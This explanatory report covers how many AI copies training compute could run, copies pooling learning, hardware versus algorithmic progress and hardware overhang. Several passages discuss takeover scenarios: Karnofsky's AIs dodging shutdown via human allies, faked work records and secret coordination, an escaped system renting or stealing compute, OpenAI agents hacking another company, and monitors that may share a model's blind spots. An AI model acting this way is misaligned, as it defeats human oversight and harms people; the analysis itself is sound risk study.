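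Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way around human attempts to switch off their servers, though he agrees that such attempts would make things harder for them. For instance, they could recruit human allies to rent property and servers, or fake records so that they appeared to be doing their assigned work. They could wait until they had enough resources before becoming openly hostile. He admits that these scenarios are speculative. Having many copies would also not be enough, since the copies would have to coordinate in secret and evade the developers' security.

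Karnofsky says that Cotra's central estimates would give an even larger figure, because the compute needed for training would rise by more than the compute needed to run each copy. But the result depends heavily on how much compute it takes to run a mind. At Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same 10³⁰ FLOP gives 30 million years instead of 300 million.

### The same sum for a training run in 2026

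Current training runs are much smaller. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, and if training compute has grown fivefold a year since then, the largest runs of 2026 use around 10²⁷ FLOP. This is an extrapolation, not a published figure for any model. GPT-5 probably took less, at most about 10²⁶ FLOP by the ratios in *Contra Alexander*. At the higher figure,

10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹³ seconds,

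or about 300,000 years. This would be a workforce larger than Google's for one year, a thousandth of the population in Karnofsky's example.

The sum assumes that a present-day model is the equal of a human mind, which no amount of division can establish. The running cost of a language model also has nothing to do with the brain. By Erdil's formula, a model takes about two FLOP per weight for each token. A model with 100 billion weights that writes 80 tokens a second therefore needs

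2 × 10¹¹ × 80 = 1.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to generate one stream of text for about 2 million years, but a year of text from a language model may be worth much more or much less than a year of human work.

The calculation also counts only arithmetic. When a model writes, its chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Erdil estimates that in one typical arrangement for Llama 3 70B, the chips achieve only about 17% of their maximum rate. The same hardware might therefore run several times fewer copies than the simple division suggests. However, AI companies own chips besides those they used for a single training run, and could run copies on some of them if they were willing to serve fewer customers.

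### Copies that learn together

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that having many identical digital copies brings a further advantage, because they can pool what they learn in a way that people cannot. A person who has learned chemistry has to explain it in sentences, and the listener has to learn from those, because people can't transfer the connections in their brains. If a thousand copies of a neural network each study something different, every copy can end up with what all of them have learned.

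This works because the copies have the same weights in the same places. Each copy computes how to change its weights from its own data. The computer averages the changes and applies the result to every copy, so they remain identical. A change to 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, carries 1.6 trillion bits of information, compared with perhaps a few hundred in a sentence.

Developers already use this method in training. They give different groups of chips different data, and as Erdil notes, the groups have to combine their changes after every step. This is one reason a language model can learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. The method requires very fast connections between the chips, and the copies have to remain digital and identical. Brains differ from one another, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's brain.

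Hinton's argument is stronger for training than for deployed agents, whose weights normally stay fixed while they work. If one agent discovers how to fix a fault in a program, it has to write the solution down and the others have to read it, much as human colleagues would. Developers can later train the next version on records of the agents' work, and then every copy benefits. If companies found a reliable way to update agents continuously while they work, the advantage Hinton describes would apply to those agents too.

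### How many agents companies run

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026). That figure, which excludes agents run by Anthropic's customers, is far below Karnofsky's 300 million. The agents are also not yet equivalent to independent human researchers. In 26% of Anthropic's research and development, they could complete most of a task from a brief instruction under human supervision. They did none of the measured work without human involvement.

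An investigation by METR provides a rough check on what these agents achieve. METR studied Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives METR's range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research.

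A doubling is large for a company, but much less than we would expect if each agent were worth a researcher and progress rose in proportion to the number of agents. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the shortfall comes from the agents' limited abilities and how much from the difficulty of dividing the work. Anthropic has considered a much larger effect. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a possible future in which AI does most of the development, humans set the direction, and a company of 100 people does the work of 100,000.

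### What numbers can and cannot do

The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* notes that copies help only where they can divide the work, and even then they must spend effort communicating. It suggests that a single fast mind could therefore do anything a comparable group could. People in a group have the advantage of knowing different things and trying different approaches, but the guide points out that one fast mind could try those approaches in turn.

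Science offers some evidence on what happens when the number of workers grows enormously. One participant in the guide's discussion used four lists of important advances to estimate output per scientist. He found that it fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read or use most of what others publish.

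Others in the discussion thought that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries first. One of them had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. His first publishable experiment was simple, but every later one was much harder. The first participant's figures seemed to imply that the world could keep its present rate of progress with only as many scientists as it had in the 1700s, which the graphene researcher doubted. Those figures are weak evidence, because anyone who lists the most important advances is likely to pick the few most striking ones from each period, however many there were. AI copies might share results better than scientists do, but they would still have to make the harder discoveries.

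Copies are also likely to repeat one another's errors. Suppose that each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a fault in a program. If they make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three miss it is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008,

or less than 1%. If they are copies with exactly the same blind spot, it is still 20%, and a million copies would do no better. Real systems fall somewhere in between. A language model chooses its words partly at random, and developers can give copies different instructions or combine models from different companies. But a thousand copies of one model are not worth a thousand independent opinions.

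The same similarity could make copies more dangerous if their aims were bad. Human conspirators have to find others who share their goals and can keep a secret, but copies of one AI might share a goal from the start. *Superintelligence 5* lists this among the advantages of digital minds. A shared goal would help the copies coordinate, as Karnofsky's argument requires. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company show that hundreds of agents can join in a harmful action nobody told them to carry out, though these agents were not trying to seize power.

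Large numbers of agents are also harder to supervise. At Anthropic, an automated monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 in August, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). According to Mint, a second system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. The company can add monitors as it adds agents, but it can't add human reviewers in the same way. If the monitors were copies of the model they were checking, they might miss the same problems it does.

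Karnofsky's calculation does not explain why the copies would want to defeat humanity. He asks readers to assume for the sake of argument that people have "for some weird reason" built AIs that coordinate to overthrow them, and leaves motives to other essays. Elsewhere on Cold Takes, he writes that with care or luck, advanced AIs might reliably behave as intended and serve as helpers. In that case, 300 million copies would provide an enormous amount of useful labour, although people could still misuse it.

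If the AIs had hostile aims, keeping their numbers small might not be enough. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes a world with few AIs and many chips as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." A single system that escaped human control could rent or steal computing power and copy itself. More chips would make such an escape more dangerous, but the system would first need the ability to escape and a reason to do so.

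## How much of AI progress comes from hardware, and how much from algorithms?

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, better chips account for only about 15% of the yearly growth in effective compute, higher spending and longer training runs for about 45%, and better algorithms for about 40%. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so widely that its share could be a third or well over half. Some algorithms also help only when run on very large amounts of hardware, so no exact division is possible.

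### One year's growth, divided up

Physical compute is the money a developer spends multiplied by the computing that each dollar buys. Effective compute also includes the efficiency of the algorithms:

effective compute = spending × computing per dollar × algorithmic efficiency.

Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at 5 times a year and the growth of computing per dollar at 1.49 times. Dividing the first by the second leaves a factor of about 3.36 for spending, which covers both buying more chips and using them for longer. Epoch AI's separate figure for the growth of training costs is 3.5, so the numbers fit together well. Its list of trends includes no rate for algorithms. With the commonly cited estimate of 3, effective compute grows by

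3.36 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 15

times a year.

Because these factors multiply, the simplest way to compare them is to count doublings. A 15-fold increase is about 3.9 doublings, since 2 to the power of 3.9 is 15. The doublings from each source add up to the total:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Doublings per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computing per dollar | 1.49 | 0.58 | 15% |
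| More spending and longer runs | 3.36 | 1.75 | 45% |
| Better algorithms | 3 | 1.58 | 41% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.) Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth of training compute is 4 to 6 times a year. At either end of that range, better chips still account for 14% to 16% of the total.

If computing per dollar had stopped improving and everything else had continued, effective compute would have grown about tenfold a year instead of 15-fold. This seriously weakens the hardware-only scenario, in which better chips drive all the progress. But spending can't grow at the present rate for long. At 3.5 times a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. If budgets and the length of runs stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year, and better chips would account for over a quarter of that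 growth. Moore's Law could therefore matter more over several decades than it has during the spending boom.

### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on about 500 machines that companies, governments and universities built for AI between 2019 and 2025. The performance of the leading machines grew 2.5-fold a year, because the number of chips in each machine and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

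That seems to give better chips a far larger part than the 15% above. The main reason is that the chips also became more expensive. The hardware cost of a leading machine rose 1.9-fold a year, faster than the number of chips in it. Performance per dollar therefore grew only about

2.5 ÷ 1.9 ≈ 1.3

times a year. A company that buys chips twice as fast at twice the price gets better chips, but its budget buys no more computing than before.

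The growth of these machines accounts for most of the growth in training compute. The leading company-owned machines became about three times as fast each year when Pilz and colleagues counted each one in its fastest number format. Chips can do more operations a second on numbers with fewer digits, and developers increasingly trained their models with such numbers. The longest training runs also grew 1.4-fold a year. Together these give

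3.0 × 1.4 = 4.2,

which matches an earlier estimate of how fast the training compute of the largest models grew between 2018 and 2024.

Demand can make total computing power grow quickly even when performance per dollar barely improves. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity that buyers added each quarter grew at a rate of roughly sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Performance per dollar was almost flat at the time, so companies got the extra computing power mainly by spending more.

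In March 2025 the leading machine was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and used as much power as 250,000 American households. Its successor, Colossus 2, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million chips of the same generation. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continued, the leading machine of June 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. They expected power to be the main obstacle, though companies might get around it by splitting a training run among several sites. Their data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the growth rates are more reliable than any ranking of owners.

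### How fast do algorithms improve?

Researchers can't measure the efficiency of algorithms directly, so they estimate how much less compute developers need each year to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement falls to a third, algorithms have become three times as efficient.

The estimate of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result showed how well a model predicted the next word in a standard collection of text. They started from a known pattern, in which a model's error falls as its size *N* and its amount of training text *D* increase:

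error = *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ.

The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. Ho and colleagues assumed that better algorithms make every part of the model and every word of text more effective by a fixed percentage each year, and they looked for the percentages that best fitted the results. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, and the interval corresponds to factors from 1.8 to 5.3.

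Next-word prediction is a narrow test, and it covers only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, took a different approach with other colleagues the following year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

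*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*.

Here *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because developers had trained these with the same methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To keep *C* the same while *b* rises by 0.297, ln *F* can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, so the compute requirement falls each year by a factor of

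e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The weak point is *k*, which is estimated from three families of four models each. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. Extra compute seemed to help less in Llama 3.1, so the calculated share of the industry's progress due to algorithms is larger. With statistical uncertainty included, the factor ranges from 1 to 50.

The highest estimate is from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025). Scher used models from 2023 to 2025 and a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he found the first model to reach it, then measured how fast the lowest compute used to reach it fell as later models came out. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

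That average depends heavily on one score threshold. The compute needed to score 45 or more fell at a rate of about 30,000-fold a year, based on a few months of data. Without this threshold, the weighted average drops from 60-fold to about 25-fold. Scher himself expected a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

| Estimate | Models | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed |
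|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Error in predicting text, given size, data and date | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 179 models on 38 benchmarks | Capability of leading models, given their compute | About 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| MIRI (2025) | 2023–2025 | Least compute needed to match an earlier score | 16- to 60-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the difference arises because MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with an earlier model, which is easier than building the first of its kind. Developers who follow know that the goal is possible, and can often train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. Catch-up rates are useful for predicting how soon many companies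 or criminals could afford an ability that only one company has today. They are a poor guide to how fast the most advanced systems improve, so the figure of 60 does not belong in the growth calculation above.

The later studies also include some gains from post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason through problems. Post-training has become much more important since 2023, but none of the studies covers it fully because developers rarely publish how much compute they spend on it.

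Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, challenged Scher's result in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. He suspected that it came mostly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed both and still got a median of 16 and an average of 44, so Shah withdrew that objection. He still thought the estimates were too high, because newer developers may train their models specifically to do well on benchmarks. Newer models also need less training because they do more calculation each time they answer. Shah agreed, however, that 3 was too low for catching up. Scher offered to bet on his own numbers. Shah declined, but forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

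*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between companies explain part of the fall, and better algorithms account for about a factor of 3 a year. That factor is close to the 2024 estimate, which was for training models rather than running them.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviews all these methods and criticizes his own. His 2024 study assumed that every developer had equally good algorithms at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower once this is corrected for. Ho also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, with GPT-3, from 2020. They took about as much compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on a broad test of knowledge, which implies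 that algorithms improved by a factor of 2 to 5 a year. Overall, including post-training, Ho guesses a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the truth lies between 2 and 50.

Higher estimates of algorithmic progress make the share from better chips even smaller. If the factor is 6 instead of 3, algorithms account for 53% of the growth in effective compute and better chips for 12%. With Ho's guess of 10, the shares are 59% and 10%.

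Ho now thinks that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for much of what these studies measure. At 10 times a year, progress over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would amount to roughly a million-fold gain, and he doubts that the differences in their design could explain so much. Developers have also learned to filter out poor text and generate training material aimed at the skills they want, and companies spend billions of dollars on data. The studies count all of this as algorithmic progress because it reduces the compute needed for a given result.

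### Gains that appear only at large scale

The 2024 study implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient in roughly a decade. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained small language models, changed one feature at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped. With published estimates for the changes they didn't test, such as better data, the total gain was still less than 100-fold.

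Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing progress by training larger models. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a summary forward. The transformer, which replaced it, can relate all the words in a passage to one another at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extended both trends to the training compute of 2023 and estimated that the gap would be 352-fold, even for an early transformer.

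A second gain came from a better way to divide compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to put most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that size and text should grow equally. Following their advice saved little in small models, but an estimated factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. The remaining improvements contributed only 2.6, which gives a total of about

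352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

This averages about 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. The two changes that work better at larger scale account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings.

A hypothetical example shows how such changes make it hard to separate hardware progress from algorithmic progress. Suppose a new method halves the compute needed for a small model, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in training compute. If a company increases its training compute a hundredfold, the method will cut the compute needed by a factor of eight instead of two. A statistician would record a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, although nobody had invented anything in the meantime.

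The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs of equal ability, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

Gains of this kind can't be assigned wholly to hardware or to algorithms. The transformer would have remained a modest improvement without a large increase in compute, but developers without the transformer would have needed hundreds of times as much compute for the same result. For someone limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved just 20-fold in ten years, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's Law over the same period.

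The figure of 352 is uncertain because the largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated about 100,000-fold beyond that. They also acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if tuned as carefully as transformers have been. The experiments include no inventions after 2023, so they leave out most of the recent work on reasoning. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is much better supported than the exact size of that advantage in the largest models.

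### Does better hardware lead to better algorithms?

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) compared progress in algorithms and hardware in six fields of computing. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* (2017) summarises it as finding that hardware and algorithms contributed roughly comparable amounts of progress. Hanson, who had once questioned Moravec's claim that AI keeps pace with hardware, thought the most likely explanation was that better hardware causes better algorithms. Grace's paper predates modern language models and is now mainly of historical interest.

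Faster hardware plausibly helps researchers find better algorithms by letting them test more ideas through trial and error. *Moore's Law and AGI Timelines* gives the example of a very simple function that lets each unit in a neural network pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Researchers were slow to adopt it because theory had suggested that networks needed smoother functions, and they still found it hard to explain fully why it worked better.

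The same essay offers another explanation for the match that Grace found, which is that people may choose to study fields where algorithms have improved a lot and neglect fields, such as sorting and file compression, where progress has slowed. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study describes a later survey of more than 100 families of algorithms that gives this some support. For problems of moderate size, between 30% and 43% of the families had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated. Faster computers were available for all of them, so better hardware does not by itself guarantee better algorithms.

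Ho and colleagues also describe a direct test in a field unrelated to language models. In 2020, researchers ran modern programs for solving logic puzzles on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on modern computers. The two combinations solved a similar number of puzzles, so twenty years of better algorithms had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. The new algorithms worked well on old machines, but the test can't show whether researchers could have discovered them without faster computers.

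Some evidence suggests that large amounts of compute help with discovery in AI too. A team at the University of Chicago reviewed past algorithmic advances for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* and found that researchers had needed a great deal of compute to develop and confirm the largest ones. Whether AI systems could keep improving algorithms with a fixed stock of chips depends partly on how much discovery relies on compute.

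The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that over the long run, methods that make good use of growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. His examples included chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where general methods of search and learning eventually beat programs into which researchers had written their own understanding. Falling computing costs are central to his argument because they explain why certain algorithms win. The transformer's success fits this argument, but inventing it was still an advance in algorithms.

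### GPT-5: a better model from a smaller training run

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that a developer can make a large advance without a larger training run. Continuing the hundredfold growth in training compute between earlier numbered GPT models would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP, according to the news site Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model.

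On the capability scale from the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 at its "high" setting. The difference of 0.56 is about as much as the best models usually gain in a year. Their equation also gives a rough idea of how much compute OpenAI would have needed to get the same improvement from a larger run alone:

e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 28

times the training compute of GPT-4.5. With the values of *k* from the individual Llama families, the answer ranges from about 16 to over 100.

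GPT-5's higher score came partly from better training and partly from its ability to work through a problem at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first such reasoning models benefited about as much from this ability as from a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, but each answer takes much more compute to produce. OpenAI therefore used less compute in training and more whenever someone asked GPT-5 a hard question. The figure for training compute also excludes the experiments OpenAI needed to develop its methods. Epoch AI expected the smaller training run to be an exception, and thought GPT-6 would probably take more compute to train.

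## Does spare hardware make a sudden jump more likely?

Spare hardware would make a sudden jump in AI more likely if chips kept getting cheaper for many years while nobody knew how to write the software for human-level AI. Whoever found the method could then immediately run it on an enormous stock of cheap computers. Researchers call this stock a hardware overhang. AI companies now use chips about as fast as they can get them, so the overhang is probably much smaller than the people who first described it expected. But training a model takes far more compute than running it, so a company that finishes training a powerful model can immediately run a great many copies.

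### Where the idea came from

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang as a situation in which the world already has enough computers to run many copies of a powerful AI when someone first writes the software. The owners could switch those computers to the new AI, and there would soon be many copies of it. Without an overhang, hardware is still expensive when the software is written, so the first powerful systems are costly and rare.

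Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) starts from an argument much like the first three steps of the hardware-only scenario. According to this argument, someone would probably write the software within two decades of brain-level hardware becoming cheap, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060. Sandberg's blog post *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises their reply, using "singularity" to mean an intelligence explosion.

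They doubted that the software would follow so easily. Faster hardware had helped with chess, text processing and computer vision, but better software had often brought larger gains. Hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, yet machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much. Sandberg suspected that AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers had to do one after another, so ten thousand researchers probably couldn't do in one year what a thousand could do in ten.

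How suddenly AI takes off depends on whether hardware or software was the limit. If it was hardware, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford. They will have little computing power left for more copies, so the takeoff can go no faster than hardware growth. If it was software, hardware will have kept improving long after it was good enough for human-level AI, so the developers can immediately run many copies of the AI, run it faster, or build a larger version.

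For example, suppose that running one human-level AI takes a computer that costs $1 billion today, and that the price of computing halves every two years. If someone writes the software today, $1 billion pays for one copy. If the software takes another 20 years, the price will have halved ten times, and the same money will pay for

2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies.

After 40 years it will pay for about a million.

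By Shulman and Sandberg's argument, people who think AI software is extremely hard to write should expect AI to come later but much more suddenly, yet they often conclude that there is little to fear. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue consistently for an explosion that is both late and smooth. In this late scenario, a discovery about software sets off the jump after fast chips have failed for decades to bring about AI, whereas in the hardware-only scenario the chips themselves bring it about.

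Sandberg thought a sudden jump would be dangerous because most societies would be unprepared after years of disappointing results. Developers would have little time to make the AI docile, and the prize for being first would tempt them to neglect safety. He considered slowing Moore's Law but doubted that anyone would want to. He also suggested speeding up research on brain emulation, hoping to produce a machine mind before much spare hardware had built up. He admitted this could go wrong too, since neuroscience might also get stuck while chips improved.

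Salamon (2011) made the same argument about speed. If software is what limits AI, by the time someone writes it, the available hardware may run it far faster than a human thinks. In 2012 she and Muehlhauser called this stock of hardware a "computing overhang". Muehlhauser and Bostrom repeated the idea in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014), warning that AIs could quickly outnumber people and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds. The warning about numbers is more plausible, because extra chips increase the number of copies much more than the speed of each one.

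Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the overhang part of a general account of how fast a machine might improve. *Superintelligence 6*, another guide from the online reading group on his book, gives his formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Bostrom describes the speed of progress as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance. Inventing an algorithm that makes a system twice as capable may take a team years, but renting enough computers to get the same gain may take only days. The formula helps to organise the argument, but it can't predict how fast an intelligence explosion would be, because nobody has a way to measure either quantity. One member of the group also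 asked why Bostrom used division, when he had only said that progress rises with effort and falls with resistance.

### Bostrom's verdict on faster chips

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a later guide in the series, Bostrom concluded that faster hardware progress is probably undesirable. He thought it would bring machine intelligence sooner, which is probably bad because people would have less time to prepare. It would also let developers succeed with less understanding, since brute-force methods that are hopeless on a small computer may work on a large one.

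Yudkowsky had given a sharper version of this last reason in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). More computing power makes it easier to build an AI from techniques that nobody fully understands, but he knew of no reason it would make the AI easier to build safely. Humanity can survive a failure to build AI, but he feared that people would build it without making it safe, and he thought Moore's Law made that easier. When he called Moore's Law a red herring that same year, he was talking only about forecasts.

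Current AI development supports this concern. Developers use vast amounts of compute to train networks with billions of weights, and they can't explain in detail how those networks reach their answers.

Bostrom also expected faster hardware progress to leave a larger overhang, and therefore to make an intelligence explosion faster. People would have fewer chances to respond during it and find it harder to limit how much hardware an AI could get. Cheap computing would also let small projects compete, and he thought they were less likely to take safety seriously. So far, small projects have not been able to compete at the frontier, because the largest training runs need machines that cost billions of dollars. They could still catch up later, once better algorithms and cheaper chips make the same ability affordable.

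He saw one possible benefit in a fast explosion, which is that it makes a "singleton" (a single power that controls the whole world) more likely, and this could prevent conflict between rival projects. He also granted that better computers had done good indirectly, for instance by making possible the internet, where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. But he thought existing hardware was probably good enough for such purposes.

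This verdict rests on an impersonal view, in which people who do not yet exist matter as much as people who do. Someone who cares only about people alive today might want faster progress, because advanced technology could save many of them from dying.

Kenzi Amodei, whose views the guide summarises, thought Bostrom was probably right about hardware but questioned two of his arguments. She doubted that anyone could tell when the world has enough computing power, because people in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty and would have missed most of what computers went on to do.

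Her other objection was that waiting may be riskier than Bostrom assumed, which would make faster hardware look less bad. Bostrom thought humanity was fairly safe at present, compared with the danger of building superintelligent AI. But astronomers can detect about 10²² stars and have found no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. Some step between a lifeless planet and a spacefaring civilisation must therefore be extremely hard, and humanity may not have reached it yet. A hostile AI that spread through space would be just as visible, so takeovers of this kind can't explain why astronomers have found nothing. If the hard step lies ahead, it is more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that humanity would face before advanced AI.

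One reader replied that an AI could destroy a civilisation and then stay on its home planet. Another thought the hard step was probably the origin of cells, which happened long ago. The objection depends on a guess about when that step occurs, so it is only a weak reason to welcome faster chips.

### Is there still hardware to spare?

Grace, who led the reading group, thought that such overhangs would probably be gone by the time anyone built a human-level machine. Bostrom had imagined such a machine improving rapidly by reading the internet. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 6*, Grace asked why its developers would not have let it read the internet earlier, to help it reach human level. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and useful, developers will already have bought a lot of it while their systems were still worse than people. An overhang is also a gain that developers can use only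 once. She was right about reading, since language models learned from a large part of the internet while they were still much worse than people at most work.

Another member of the group thought an enormous reserve would remain. Suppose the first human-level AI runs on $100 million of hardware. A large government could spend $100 billion and get a thousand times as much. Engineers could also make the code a thousand times as efficient. Together, these changes would give the AI a millionfold gain in about two years without it doing anything to improve itself. Grace asked why nobody would have improved the code earlier.

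Spending on hardware has since moved in the direction she expected. Colossus cost $7 billion, so $100 billion would have paid for only about 14 such machines. The comparison is rough, because the estimate was about running an AI and companies build these machines largely for training. But it shows that developers spent much of the imagined reserve while their systems still fell short of independent human researchers.

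AI companies keep their chips busy with training, experiments and customers. Someone who discovered a much better method would find few good chips idle and would have to take chips from other AI work. The lack of idle chips protects people less than it may seem to, because a company can quickly move its chips from one model to another.

A single training run also uses only part of the hardware a company owns. *Taboo “compute overhang”* points out that researchers have no agreed definition of the term. Its preferred meaning is that developers could quickly make their largest training runs much larger. There is some overhang in this sense. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, so it could have done a larger run if it had thought one worthwhile.

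The largest reserve of spare hardware comes from the difference between the compute needed to train a model and the compute needed to run it. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger devrandom argued that if developers reach human-level AI with something like today's language models, the training hardware will be able to run millions of copies at once. Karnofsky's army of copies depends on the same difference. The chips become available when training ends, so this kind of overhang doesn't require them to sit idle for years.

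How sudden the change would be depends on what the company was running before. If its previous model was nearly as good and already had millions of copies at work, the new model would be a modest improvement. If only the new model could manage a long project without help, millions of copies with that ability might be running within days. Spare hardware would then greatly increase the effect of the jump in ability, but training would have caused the jump.

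### A measurement from chess

In chess, researchers can measure how much better people could have used the computers they had. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Michael Hippke tested how a modern program would have performed on old machines. He ran Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in 10,000 simulated matches against slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate slower computers, he limited the number of positions Stockfish could examine, then used old speed tests to match each limit to a processor and a year.

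Stockfish needed only 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's rating of about 2,850. Moravec's figure for Deep Blue is about 44,000 times that. An Intel 486 from 1994 could do 70 MIPS, so with the right software, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue beat him. In a 2021 follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke reports that Stockfish would have been rated about 3,000 on a desktop processor from 1997. That 150-point advantage over Kasparov corresponds to an expected score of about 70%.

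Stockfish was at most slightly more than ten years ahead of the best programs of each period, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. Computers can thus be good enough for a task long before anyone writes the right program. If someone had invented Stockfish 8 in the mid-1990s, computer chess would have advanced by about a decade at once. Instead, programmers found its methods gradually, using up the overhang in small steps, and the ratings of the best programs rose fairly steadily. Nobody could measure the overhang until afterwards.

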